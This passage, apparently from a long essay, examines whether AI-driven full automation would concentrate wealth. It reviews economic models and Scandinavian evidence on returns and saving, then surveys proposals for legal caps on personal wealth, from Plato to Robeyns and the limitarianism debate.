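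These losses change how saving responds to automation. Albrecht assumed that savers would supply any amount of capital at one fixed return. In Moll and colleagues' model, the economy can hold more capital only if the fortunes that survive grow faster, and their owners will save enough for that only if the return is higher. Automation makes firms want more capital, so it raises returns permanently:

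return = impatience + p × θ × net capital share

Here p is the chance of losing everything in a given year, θ is defined as before, and the net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. Suppose p is 4 percent and θ is 2. At a net capital share of 30 percent, the return is 2.4 percentage points above the rate of impatience, and surviving fortunes grow by 1.2 percent a year. At a share of 90 percent, the gap is 7.2 points, and they grow by 3.6 percent a year.

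The faster fortunes grow before a disaster hits them, the larger the biggest ones get. Moll and colleagues show that wealth then follows a Pareto distribution, with many small fortunes and a few very large ones, and that inequality at the top of this distribution equals the net capital share. If wealth includes the value of future wages, the richest 1 percent of households with the same wage own a fraction 0.01^(1 − net capital share) of that group's wealth.

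| Net capital share | Richest 1%'s share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

Moll and colleagues studied partial automation, so the bottom rows apply their formula well beyond its intended use. The top row is also far too low for today's economy. They put actual top-end inequality at around 0.7, but the simple model produces only 0.2. They close the gap by adding risky investments to the model.

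In this model, luck alone produces extreme concentration, even when families have equal patience, returns and taxes. Trammell and Patel expect families to get better at protecting their fortunes, but that wouldn't reduce concentration here, because the formula for the top 1 percent's share doesn't include p, the chance of loss. When losses are rarer, returns are also lower, and the two effects cancel out. Rarer losses would keep the same families on top for longer, but shares of wealth would freeze at their starting levels only if losses stopped completely.

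Moll and colleagues estimate how much of the rise in American inequality came from automating routine jobs after 1980. In an extended version of their model, automation raises their measure of income inequality at the top from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the rise that Piketty and two coauthors had estimated. Interest on safe government debt fell over these decades, but Moll and colleagues base their claim that returns rose on what wealthy investors earn on everything they own, which they argue is the return that matters. They estimate that this return rose between 1980 and 2007, and that it rose by 0.7 to 2 percentage points relative to economic growth.

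Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their model to match the fall in labor's share of American income. If Atkinson is right that labor's share hasn't really fallen, their result overstates how much of the inequality is due to automation.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a different kind of luck, in which some of the 2,000 simulated households earn persistently better returns than others. When the standard deviation of returns across households is 5 percentage points, the richest 1 percent end up with 24 percent of wealth. Their share is 12 percent when the standard deviation is 3 points and 39 percent when it is 7. Wossnig also tested how much each assumption affects the outcome, and the spread of returns had by far the largest effect.

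Wealth concentration in the simulation levels off, partly because 2 percent of households die each year and are replaced by newcomers with little wealth, and partly because workers keep buying shares out of their wages, which full automation would largely prevent. In Wossnig's simulation, machines take over about 95 percent of routine tasks and 99 percent of cognitive ones, and the remaining tasks complement the machines. The leveling off is therefore much weaker evidence about an economy that doesn't need workers than about a heavily automated one that still does.

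### Owners who can charge more than cost

In most of these models, anyone can build another machine, so competition keeps a machine from earning more than the going return. In Wossnig's paper, computing power earns a competitive return, but the owner of an AI model can charge more than the model costs to run. Wossnig sets this difference, which economists call a rent, at a quarter of the value produced in cognitive work, or about 13 percent of the economy's output.

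If the owner is foreign and the rent is untaxed, the owner keeps using the rent to buy shares in the country's companies and ends up with about 70 percent of the capital stock. In a separate run without this rent, foreigners start with 60 percent of the capital, but domestic savers gradually buy most of it, leaving foreigners with less than 5 percent after about 170 simulated years. The foreign owner's large share in the first case therefore comes from the rent. An owner with a lasting rent can increase its share of the capital without being more patient than others or investing more skillfully.

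The 70 percent figure depends on the basic model's assumption that the foreign owner can spend the rent only on the country's assets. If the owner can also spend it on the country's goods, less of it goes into buying companies. But if the rent grew along with automation, the foreign share would approach 100 percent.

When the owners live in the country, the rent goes to domestic shareholders, and the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owners are foreign. The richest 1 percent hold about 17 percent of wealth in both cases, because shareholders receive the rent in proportion to the shares they own. In reality, stakes in AI companies are much more concentrated than those in companies generally, so the model probably understates the effect at the very top.

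These results depend on the rent lasting. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026, so the rent is a guess about their future, and competition could erode it. If many companies offered equally good models, prices would fall toward cost, and AI would become another machine that anyone could buy. Whether a few companies keep control of AI may therefore matter as much for ownership as whether AI replaces workers.

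Wossnig also simulates a wealth tax in a version of the model without the rent. A tax of 1 percent a year reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.19, and a tax of 2 percent reduces it to 0.15. These effects are implausibly large for such low rates, partly because the state takes payment in shares at book value, with no fire sales or fall in prices. As the state gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy, household wealth becomes more equal partly because households own less of the total.

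### When automation shrinks the capital stock

Automation does not necessarily increase the capital stock. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy where households can't insure themselves against losing their skills, and compares its long-run state with and without automation. Automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock in a pessimistic scenario and raises both in an optimistic one.

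Two of the three assumptions that account for most of the difference concern retraining and how much of the profit from automation goes to domestic households. In the pessimistic scenario, automation makes it harder to gain skills and easier to lose them, so the skilled share of the population falls from half to 31 percent. Reversing the retraining assumption while keeping automation the same substantially raises output, consumption and capital.

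The remaining assumption is that automation makes existing machines obsolete. In the pessimistic scenario, this roughly triples depreciation, from 6 to about 18 percent a year, and the economy has to use output to replace the lost capital. As in Albrecht's argument, treating obsolescence as a physical loss exaggerates the damage.

Bayraktar uses American data on AI adoption, investment, wages, share ownership and spending to place the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. With a result so close to the boundary, we can't predict with much confidence which scenario the country will end up in, especially since Bayraktar chose the strength of the retraining and obsolescence effects instead of estimating them.

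Capital dominance can't occur in this model. Its Cobb–Douglas production function fixes physical capital's share of output at 36 percent before depreciation, and automation makes skilled workers more valuable. Even in the pessimistic scenario, people earn a little over half of output as wages. The model is more useful for studying the transition, when the number of people who own shares already affects who gains from automation.

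### Calibrations that may be out of date

Korinek and Suh based the timing of their two AGI scenarios on AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 forecast that AGI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. Counting from then, full automation would arrive between 2028 and 2043. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which would have been mid-2026, but no such collapse happened.

This doesn't show that the technology is behind schedule, because wages might lag behind it for a reason Korinek and Suh give. When AI becomes able to do a large group of tasks at once, people keep doing most of them until someone builds enough computing power. Meanwhile, computing power earns unusually high returns. Wages fall as more computing power comes into use, then recover if enough other tasks still need people.

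The slow scenario may have held up less well. Its rate of 1 percent a year reproduces a century of steady growth, most of which came before machines could handle language. If AI removed half of the remaining human tasks within seven years, the economy would cross the first threshold in the table, and a calibration based on the past would not predict it.

Assumptions about which workers AI replaces also look doubtful. Moll and colleagues base their estimates on routine jobs, which earlier software and equipment could take over. In Bayraktar's model, automation raises the pay of skilled workers. Wossnig instead assumes that AI displaces the more skilled half of the workforce, which better fits the recent spread of language models into office work. Skilled workers are the most able to save and buy shares, so if they lost their wages first, ownership could become more concentrated well before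 machines could do everything.

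## Whether large fortunes would keep outgrowing small ones

Much of the disagreement about future ownership is about whether large fortunes would grow faster than small ones. Shares of wealth can stay fixed only if all fortunes grow at about the same rate, but Trammell and Patel expect rich people to earn higher returns and save more of what they earn. Nobody can observe a fully automated economy, but Norway and Sweden have unusually complete records of what their residents own, which show how fortunes grow while most people still earn wages.

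### Returns in Norway and Sweden

In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) found that people in Norway at the 90th percentile of wealth earned annual returns on their wealth 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. They used the records of every taxpayer from 2004 to 2015. These records cover wealth because Norway taxes it, so residents report their assets every year.

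Much of that gap is between savers and debtors. Near the bottom, many people owe more than they own, and interest payments push their returns below zero. For financial assets alone, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is only 1.6 percentage points. This smaller gap is a better guide to whether large fortunes outgrow modest ones, although returns on total wealth rise more steeply within the richest fifth.

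Some people consistently earn higher returns than others. Wealth, age, types of asset and other observable traits explain about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a permanent average return for each person raises the share explained to half, and these averages have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Parents with high returns also tend to have children with high returns, though the children of parents with the highest returns fall back toward the average.

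In *Rich Pickings?*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) studied every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007. Actual returns over so few years are mostly noise, so they estimated the return each household could expect from the assets it held. This expected return exceeded the return on a risk-free investment by 4.5 to 5 percentage points a year for households between the 30th and 90th percentiles of wealth, and by 8.3 points for the richest 0.01 percent.

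Bach and colleagues found that the rich earned higher returns because they held more shares and private companies, and so took risks that other people couldn't or wouldn't take. They found no sign that the rich were better at choosing investments. Larger American foundations also earned higher returns over 28 years, as Piketty found for larger university endowments, but their exposure to the stock market fully explained the difference. Within pairs of Swedish twins, wealth and expected returns were as closely related as in the whole population, so the link can't come only from family background.

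A high average return can overstate how fast a risky fortune usually grows. Someone who gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of the money. As a rule of thumb, volatility reduces compound growth by half its square. The richest 0.01 percent of Swedes faced a yearly volatility of 27.5 percent from risks specific to their holdings, which reduces their 8.3 points by about 3.8, to 4.5. That is roughly what a middling household could expect.

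The typical fortune at the very top may therefore grow no faster than ordinary savings. The group's total wealth still grows faster because a few of its members' fortunes grow exceptionally fast. In a column for VoxEU, Bach and colleagues calculated that if households simply reinvested their returns, the top 0.01 percent's share of wealth would grow by an average of 4.5 percent a year.

Fagereng and colleagues attribute more of the difference in returns to skill and financial knowledge, noting that returns differ persistently even on insured bank deposits, which carry no risk. But banks also pay higher rates on large balances, and Norwegians own few shares, so risk can explain less of the difference in their returns. Bach and colleagues also value private companies using the market prices of comparable firms, while Fagereng and colleagues use tax values. Bach and colleagues' emphasis on risk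 seems more convincing for the largest fortunes, which consist mostly of shares and private companies.

Norwegian private companies returned an average of 10.4 percent a year after inflation, but the median return was 0.5 percent. Small savers who can't invest in such companies miss a few very large gains, but also many poor returns. In Sweden, owners of private companies earned no more than their risks warranted.

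The growing role of private companies in the United States could still widen the gap between large and small fortunes. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies have grown from 8 to 19 percent of corporate capital since 2000. These figures are based on data on the value of private companies' shares and the assets of nonfinancial corporations, so higher valuations could account for some of the rise, even if private companies owned no more of the country's machines and buildings than before.

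### Do the rich save more?

Returns make a fortune grow only if the owner reinvests them. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, compared what 728 American households owned in 1983 and 1989. The median saving rate was 1 percent in the bottom fifth of households by income, 24 percent in the top fifth and 51 percent in the top 1 percent. All three figures count rising asset prices as saving, and the last comes from only 86 households.

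People might save a lot only because they are having a good year. To check this, Dynan and colleagues used the value of each household's cars to predict its lasting income. The saving rate still rose from 3 percent in the bottom fifth to 29 percent in the top fifth.

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate in *Exploding wealth inequality in the United States* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2014) that the richest 1 percent of families save about 35 percent of their income and the bottom 90 percent save about nothing. If both groups kept saving at these rates when all income came from capital and the return was 10 percent a year, the top group's wealth would grow by 3.5 percent a year and the bottom group's wouldn't grow. With that difference in growth rates, a group that started with 30 percent of all wealth would own 90 percent after about 87 years.

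Comparing rich and poor families in this way can mislead, because saving is one of the ways people get rich. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, avoided this problem by ranking Americans aged 48 to 62 by lifetime earnings. They also counted pensions and Social Security as wealth. Households in the bottom 60 percent had wealth equal to about a quarter of their lifetime earnings, while those in the top 2 percent had slightly more wealth than they had earned. Without unrealized gains on assets, the top group's figure fell to 71 percent, still more than three times the figure for the bottom 60 percent.

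Llanes and colleagues also discuss a separate Norwegian study, by Fagereng and other co-authors, that reached a different result. It found that rich and poor Norwegians set aside similar shares of their income, and that the rich accumulated more only because the assets they already held rose in price. The distinction hardly matters for the future of ownership, because a shareholder who never sells gets richer whether or not economists count the gain as saving.

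It is less clear that people would save the same way without wages. Dynan and colleagues found that differences in patience alone couldn't explain why the rich saved more. Other explanations fit better, including uncertain incomes and medical bills, the wish to leave money to children, and welfare rules that discourage poor people from saving. Full automation would end the risk of losing a job, but parents would probably still want to leave something to their children.

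### How luck alone concentrates wealth

Fortunes can become unequal even when everyone saves the same share and expects the same return. Suppose four families each have $100,000, and each year a family's wealth either rises by 25 percent or falls by 20 percent, with equal chances. If each of the four possible two-year sequences happens to one family, one ends up with $156,000, two with $100,000 and one with $64,000. Any further gain for the richest family will be 25 percent of a larger sum, so the gaps tend to keep widening.

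Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, proved that luck alone can produce extreme concentration. The households in their model live forever and have the same wages, patience and ability, but each invests in its own asset and can't share the risk. If nothing redistributes wealth, a single household eventually owns nearly everything most of the time. Occasionally another household has a long enough run of high returns to overtake it.

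From equal starts, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth after t years is approximately

Φ(σ√t − 2.33)

Here σ is the yearly volatility specific to each fortune, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a volatility of 20 percent, σ√t is 2 after a century, and Φ(−0.33) is 37 percent.

| Years | 5% volatility | 10% volatility | 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 3% | 9% |
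| 100 | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| 200 | 5% | 18% | 69% |
| 400 | 9% | 37% | 95% |

Doubling the volatility of returns makes wealth concentrate four times as fast. The average return doesn't appear in the formula, so faster economic growth wouldn't change the shares or stop the median family from falling behind the average. With 20 percent volatility, the median family has 14 percent of average wealth after a century.

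Most people face less risk than that. In Sweden, the volatility specific to each household was between 6 and 9 percent across most of the wealth distribution and exceeded 20 percent only at the very top. At 8 percent volatility, it would take a century for luck to give the top 1 percent about 6 percent of all wealth.

Lasting differences in returns concentrate wealth more than yearly luck does. Bach and colleagues estimate that over a generation, Swedish households' average yearly returns after tax have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years and everyone starts with equal wealth. After four generations, the top 1 percent would own about 30 percent of wealth if each generation drew a new average return at random, and about 90 percent if children always had the same return as their parents. The Norwegian evidence suggests a figure somewhere in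 between, since families pass on only part of their advantage.

### Why wages have held fortunes together

Fernholz (2016), in *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, finds that two forces determine how unequal wealth becomes. Risk specific to each fortune increases inequality, and anything that makes large fortunes grow more slowly than small ones reduces it. Wages help reduce it because $20,000 saved from a salary doubles a fortune of $20,000 but adds only 0.1% to one of $20 million.

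Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2011), in *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy in Economies with Finitely Lived Agents*, describe a family's wealth from one generation to the next as

next generation's wealth = α × this generation's wealth + β

The random number α combines investment returns with the share of wealth that parents pass on, and β is what the family adds from its earnings. For large w, the number of fortunes above w is roughly proportional to w^(−μ), so a lower μ means more concentration at the top. Benhabib and colleagues show that μ depends on α but not on the level of earnings, because the largest fortunes belong to families that had a long run of high returns.

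For example, suppose an inheritance doubles in one generation out of four and halves in the other three. Then μ is the solution of

¼ × 2^μ + ¾ × (½)^μ = 1

which is about 1.6. If all fortunes followed this pattern, the richest 1 percent would own 18 percent of wealth. If every generation also lost a tenth of its wealth to spending, gifts or taxes, μ would rise to 2.1 and the top share would fall to 9 percent. Small regular losses therefore matter a great deal, since they compound over the same generations as the gains.

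This stable pattern requires β above zero. If families had no earnings, one that lost nearly everything could never recover, and the distribution of wealth would keep widening, as it does in Fernholz and Fernholz's model. They find that bequests can limit concentration only when households also have secure wages and don't care too much about leaving money to their heirs. Moll and colleagues' model also relies on wages in this way.

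Full automation would remove or greatly weaken this force. A regular payment to every citizen could replace it if people could save some of the payment and the payment grew with the economy. A fixed payment would eventually become negligible next to the largest fortunes, as wages had.

### Could AI advice equalize returns?

Equally good AI advice would remove some of the differences in returns that come from financial knowledge, and it would probably help most with avoidable mistakes. From 2005 to 2015, Norwegian households earned 5.4 percentage points a year more on listed shares than on safe government debt, while the market as a whole earned 11.2 points more. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the gap to households that bought shares at the peak and sold at the bottom in 2008 and 2009. An AI adviser could also move people's savings to banks that pay better rates.

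It could also reduce the role of luck. If everyone owned the same worldwide index fund, they would all earn the same return, and only differences in saving would make some fortunes grow faster than others. That would be close to the conditions under which each person's share of total wealth stays fixed.

Advice would do less to reduce differences in risk-taking. A person living on a small amount of capital might be unable to afford a crash, however good the investment looked on average. Wages now provide some protection. In Fernholz and Fernholz's model, people with a secure wage put a larger share of their savings into risky assets because they can count on the wage if the investment fails. Without wages, small savers would have good reason to be more cautious than they are now.

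The richest people may also choose not to diversify. Today, outside investors often want the person running a company to have a lot to lose if it does badly. Benhabib and colleagues mention such incentive problems as one reason households can't fully spread their risks. AI managers might make that personal stake unnecessary. But some people would probably still bet most of their wealth on a single company, and the winners could end up far ahead of everyone who held the index.

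### Competition and new firms

Because of competition, most of the benefit of an invention often goes to people other than the inventor. Trammell and Patel cite a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus to support this. They give the example of railroads, where most of the resulting growth went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, and little went to the railroads' owners or engineers.

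In a fully automated economy, the people who benefited in this way would mostly be other owners. A new kind of robot might raise the value of chips, power plants and land, but it wouldn't raise the value of anyone's labor. Buyers would also gain, in proportion to how much they spent. If competition cut the price of a product by 40 percent, someone who spent $1 million a year on it would save $400,000, and someone who spent $100 would save $40.

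Competition would make it harder to earn unusually high returns for long. If rivals could copy every profitable idea within a year, all owners would soon earn about the same rate of return. This would remove one cause of further concentration, but it wouldn't give anything to people who started with no capital.

New firms have done more to change who is rich. Among Norwegians in the poorest tenth by wealth in 2004, 21 percent of private business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7 percent of everyone else. Some of those owners may have been poor only on paper, because they had borrowed heavily to build a business. Still, the large difference shows how much people can gain from running their own company.

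High pay has created large fortunes too. Saez and Zucman (2014), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, attribute the recent rise in American wealth concentration to both soaring top incomes and more unequal saving. They also find that the wealthiest Americans are younger than in the 1960s and receive a larger share of all labor income. Because part of the recent rise came from new people earning and saving a lot, it is imperfect evidence that old fortunes grow faster by themselves.

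Full automation would end high pay as a way to become rich. If AI systems also took over founding companies, as Trammell and Patel expect, people without much capital could build fortunes from new firms only if they could get a capable AI system and keep what it earned.

### Heirs, spending and giving

Dividing an estate among several children makes wealth more equal only if rich families have more children than others. If every family had four children, each heir would get a quarter of the parents' wealth, but average wealth per person would also fall to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. If rich families' wealth grew 2 percentage points a year faster than other people's, they would need about 1.8 times as many children as everyone else in each 30-year generation to keep their heirs from pulling ahead. With a 10-point gap, they would need 20 times as many.

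Fernholz and Fernholz point out that the effect of bequests on inequality depends on the proportion of their wealth that rich and poor families pass on. If the rich passed on 98 percent and the poor 99 percent, bequests would slowly reduce inequality. If both passed on 50 percent, bequests would not reduce it, even though far more money would leave every family.

Overspending does shrink some families' fortunes, though laws have sometimes prevented it. Under a fee tail, for example, an heir could live off the family's land but couldn't sell it. Most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago, but trusts can now impose much the same restriction.

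When an heir today spends a fortune on houses, parties and servants, much of the money becomes other people's wages. In a fully automated economy, the money would go mainly to the owners of the machines that built the houses and served at the parties. The heir would lose wealth, but people who owned nothing would gain very little unless the heir preferred to hire humans.

Giving can spread wealth much more widely. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company, far more than the 10 percent of Dario Amodei's wealth that Scott Alexander mentioned. But the founders can give the equity away and keep their majority of the votes on most company decisions, so even very generous gifts might not change who controls the company.

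A gift of 80 percent cuts a fortune to a fifth. If the remainder grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth, it would take 80 years to regain its original size relative to theirs. With a 10-point gap, it would take 16 years. The effect on ownership also depends on who receives the money. A foundation that invests it and spends only part of the returns may become another large owner, whereas gifts of shares to people who have none would spread ownership directly.

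Philanthropy is also voluntary, and the people who give the most stop being very rich. If ten people own equal fortunes and nine of them give everything away, the tenth still has a fortune that can keep growing, and may pass it to heirs who give away just as little.

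## Proposed caps on personal wealth

A legal cap on wealth would set a maximum on what one person or household could own, usually through a 100 percent tax on everything above that level. It would apply even to rich people who don't want to give anything away. People have proposed such caps for more than 2,000 years, nearly always for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From Plato to the billionaire debate

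Plato, in *Laws*, described a colony of 5,040 households, each with a plot of land that it could not sell. Rulers had to make sure that nobody's wealth fell below the value of this plot. Citizens could own up to four times that value, but had to give anything more to the state and its gods. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns writes in *Introducing the Philosophy of Limitarianism* (2023) that Plato feared that either destitution or great affluence would lead to civil war. Together, the floor and the cap would have kept the richest tenth of citizens from owning more than 31 percent of the wealth, whereas the richest tenth of American households own 69 percent today.

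During the Great Depression, the Louisiana senator Huey Long led a movement called Share Our Wealth. He wanted to limit private fortunes and use the excess to guarantee every family a home and some property. In a 1934 radio speech, Long proposed a limit of $50 million but said it might have to come down to $10 million or $15 million.

In a wartime radio address, *Fireside Chat 21* (1942), President Franklin D. Roosevelt said that nobody should have an income of more than $25,000 a year after taxes, about half a million in today's dollars. A day earlier, in a message to Congress preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, he had also called for a smaller gap between high and low incomes. He then capped salaries by executive order. In February 1943 he offered to withdraw the order if Congress put a 100 percent tax on all income above the limit, including income from securities. If Congress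 refused, he hoped for rates rising from 50 to 90 percent, according to a contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *Incomes in U.S.A*. Congress cancelled the order instead.

A salary cap would do little to limit wealth under full automation, when most income would come from capital. Even a cap on all income would not limit fortunes that grow because share prices rise and the owners never sell.

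Some proposals tie the limit to what other people earn or own. In 1992 the writer Sam Pizzigati proposed a 100 percent tax on income above ten times the minimum wage, so that the rich could get richer only if the lowest pay rose. In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), Piketty proposed a yearly wealth tax that would reach 90 percent on fortunes 10,000 times the average. A fortune of that size would lose most of its value within a year, although the tax isn't strictly a cap.

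The Wealth Ceiling Project, an American campaign started in 2026, proposes a federal cap of $100 million on each household's wealth. It considers $30 million enough for two very nice houses, a luxurious life without work, the children's college fees and medical care in old age. It argues that money above that amount mainly buys power.

Calls to abolish billionaires imply a cap of $1 billion. Bansal's *Billionaires and limitarianism* describes how Zohran Mamdani made such a call while running for mayor of New York, and how the economist Michael Strain attacked it as zero-sum thinking. Njoo's unfinished draft, *Capping Extreme Wealth*, lists $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion as options for a worldwide cap. A passage from Robeyns's book, quoted in Bookrastinating's *Limitarianism*, repeats a joking proposal to take away whatever people make after reaching a billion. Robeyns thinks a billion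 is far too much and would set the cap at about 10 million euros, dollars or pounds.

Of the writers discussed here, only Trammell and Patel had AI in mind. They mention the possibility that future governments will permanently cap the ratio of the world's highest income to its median income, but they don't give a number.

| Proposal | Limit | What happens above it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
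| Plato, 4th century BC | 4 times the smallest holding | Surplus goes to the state and the gods | Preventing civil war |
| Long, 1934 | $50 million, perhaps less | Government redistributes it | Ending poverty |
| Roosevelt, 1942 | Income of $25,000 after tax | 100% tax | Paying for the war, narrowing income gaps |
| Pizzigati, 1992 | Income of 10 times the minimum wage | 100% tax | Tying top incomes to the lowest pay |
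| Piketty, 2019 | 10,000 times average wealth | Yearly tax of 90% | Keeping ownership from becoming permanent |
| Robeyns, 2017 onward | About €10 million per person | Taxes, or rules that prevent such fortunes | Political equality, unmet needs |
| Njoo, undated | $500 million to $2 billion | Surplus goes to public investment funds | Limiting private political power |
| The Wealth Ceiling Project, 2026 | $100 million per household | 100% tax | Protecting democracy and markets |
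| Trammell and Patel, 2025 | Fixed ratio of highest to median income | Left open | Stopping inequality from growing forever |

### Robeyns's arguments

Robeyns coined the word limitarianism for the view that nobody's wealth should exceed some upper limit, in a paper she began in 2012 and published in 2017. She distinguishes a political limit from an ethical one. Utrecht University's *What is limitarianism?* explains that the political limit of €10 million is a target for governments when they design taxes and other institutions. The ethical limit is about €1 million per person, or €4 million for a family of four, and she thinks people who have that much should choose to stop accumulating. Both limits are estimates for countries with good pensions, and she would allow a New Yorker without a good pension to have more.

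*Limitarianism and Capitalism* (Robeyns, 2025) describes the political limit on wealth as a "regulative ideal," a goal worth pursuing even if no country ever fully achieves it.

One of Robeyns's arguments starts from needs that nobody is paying to meet, such as poverty, homelessness and the costs of climate change. *Why Limitarianism?* (Robeyns, 2022) gives an example with three groups who have 10, 30 and 60 units of wealth. People need 20 units to escape poverty and can use at most 50 for a fully good life. The government could lift the poorest group to 20 by taking 5 units from each of the others, but the middle group would lose wealth it could use, while the richest would still have 5 units more than it could use. Robeyns would take all 10 units from the richest group.

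The example is also a reply to the philosopher Robert Huseby, who argued that limitarianism adds nothing to existing views about poverty and equality. A person who cares only about ending poverty has no reason to prefer one policy to the other. A strict egalitarian would reject both, because they leave the groups unequal.

The claim that extra money eventually stops improving a person's life has some public support. In a Dutch survey, a large majority thought that someone with €2.2 million had more than enough. Robeyns suggested in an interview with Robinson (2024), *Why We Need Limits on Extreme Wealth*, that the very rich keep accumulating wealth because they compare themselves with one another, or because they keep raising their goals in a way resembling addiction.

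Full automation could weaken this claim. If money could buy a much longer life, as some of the writers on owning galaxies expect, a person with €10 million might still gain a lot from having more. Robeyns could reply that her standard is political, so a community may decide that some benefits don't count when it sets the limit, even if the owner values them. But a community would find it much harder to dismiss extra centuries of life than extra luxuries.

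Rapid growth would also weaken the argument from unmet needs. Robeyns believes meeting today's needs would cost more than all the surplus wealth of the rich, so the middle class would have to contribute too. After 100-fold growth, a tax of about 1 percent could meet most material needs without a cap on fortunes.

The last argument, political equality, is the most relevant to an automated economy. Rich people can fund candidates, hire lobbyists and buy newspapers without giving up anything they need, while a person of ordinary means who donates to a campaign has to go without something else. Democracy Journal's *Should Billionaires Exist?* reports that groups led by the Koch brothers spent more than $20 million promoting the 2017 American tax cuts, which stood to save the Kochs up to $1.4 billion a year, or about 70 times as much. Congress might have cut taxes without the campaign, but very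 rich people would find such campaigns worth trying when the potential savings are so large.

Robeyns now accepts that this argument calls for a relative limit, because political influence depends on how much richer someone is than everyone else. She also says that limitarianism would not require any redistribution in a world where money couldn't buy influence and nobody had unmet needs.

### Would people stop investing?

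If the state took everything above a cap, people who reached it might stop building companies. The Dutch businesswoman Annemarie van Gaal makes this objection in a column quoted in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?* (Claassen and Robeyns, 2024). A reader there imagined a restaurant owner whose share of the business reaches €10 million with the third branch. The owner has no financial reason to open a fourth, so its would-be customers lose out. Another reader replied that people take risks and lose sleep for much smaller rewards, for example to have children or earn a doctorate.

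Many founders would probably keep expanding their companies after reaching a cap, because they enjoy the work or want to beat their rivals. But unlike an ordinary tax, a cap would leave them none of the further gain.

Human effort would matter much less if AI systems ran the companies, but saving would matter more, because an automated economy grows by reinvesting its income. Suppose capital earns 30 percent a year and, without a cap, everyone would reinvest all of it. People at the cap own half the capital. The state would take anything they saved, so they spend their income instead, and the economy grows by 15 percent that year rather than 30. Growth wouldn't fall if they handed over their gains and the state invested the money, but they would have little reason to do that.

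The philosophers Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Dumitru directed the incentive objection at Robeyns's political argument. They also doubted that a cap would secure political equality, since people below it could still buy influence. In reply, Dick Timmer argues in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism* that governments can slow the growth of large fortunes in ways that preserve more of people's incentive to produce, and that limits on wealth are only one of several measures that protect political equality. He also questions whether rich donors distribute money fairly.

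Flanigan and Freiman (2022) argue in *Wealth Without Limits* that billionaires are usually better placed than public officials to help the poor and solve shared problems, and that corporate leaders tend to be more accountable than officials to their fellow citizens. A company that treats people badly can lose customers and workers. In a fully automated economy, though, it wouldn't need workers, and people with no assets would have little money to spend elsewhere. Voting might then be their only way to hold anyone accountable.

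### Do people deserve their fortunes?

For Claassen and Robeyns, the most fundamental argument for a cap is that nobody morally deserves a very large fortune. People don't choose their talents, their parents or the institutions of the country they grow up in, and success depends heavily on all three.

A reader asked whether luck, if it undermines a claim to €100 million, also undermines a claim to €100,000. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* raises a related objection, that depending on other people doesn't imply an upper limit on wealth. Basketball players can't score without teammates, but nobody concludes that the rules should limit a player's points.

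These replies show that an argument from luck can't establish where to set a cap, or even that there should be one. They leave open whether owners deserve their wealth. Full automation would make it harder to argue that they do, since a person could get richer every year from inherited machines managed by AI.

Axelsen and Nielsen, in *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich*, reject limitarianism as a principle for distributing wealth, but they still think that beyond some point, a person's claim to keep more wealth becomes "preposterous" to the other people it affects. They don't give a figure for that point. Their view explains why a billionaire's complaint about losing the last billion sounds less reasonable than a shopkeeper's complaint about losing a shop.

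### Is any number arbitrary?

The proposals made since 2017 range from €10 million to $2 billion, which suggests that nobody knows at what level wealth becomes harmful. Claassen and Robeyns say their argument about businesses would hold whether voters chose a limit of €25 million or €100 million. Robeyns also accepts that different reasons for a limit can lead to different amounts. Money may stop improving a person's life at a level far below the one at which it threatens democracy.

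Njoo offers a way to think about the choice. Let u(W) be what wealth W adds to its owner's standard of living, and D(W) the harm it does by distorting politics. The best cap is the level at which one more dollar adds as much harm as benefit:

u′(W) = D′(W)

Njoo assumes that beyond some level each extra dollar buys more influence than the last, because a person needs a lot of money before they can buy a newspaper or finance a serious candidate. But nobody has measured D, so the formula can't yet be used to choose between a cap of €10 million and a cap of $1 billion.

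The Extreme Wealth Line Initiative is trying to gather evidence on the level at which harms from concentrated wealth, including harms to the economy and the environment, become unacceptable. Burchardt, Robeyns and Vaughan (2025), in *Let's be clear*, stress that this line would be an indicator, like the poverty line, and that people could use it without supporting a cap. A government might respond to extreme wealth with stronger competition law or action against tax havens. Ruling it out altogether would require something like a 100 percent tax rate or a lifetime limit on the gifts and inheritances each person may receive.

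Robeyns supports a limit on inheritance. She told Robinson that all the money it raised should go directly to people who would otherwise inherit nothing, preferably while they are young. That would answer the objection of some people who don't trust the government to spend the money.

Uncertainty about where to set a cap isn't a decisive objection to having one, because governments set speed limits and voting ages without being able to show that one exact value is right. The gap between the proposed caps is a bigger practical problem. A cap of €10 million would affect many owners of medium-sized firms, while a cap of $1 billion would directly affect fewer than a thousand Americans.

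### Who would control the companies?

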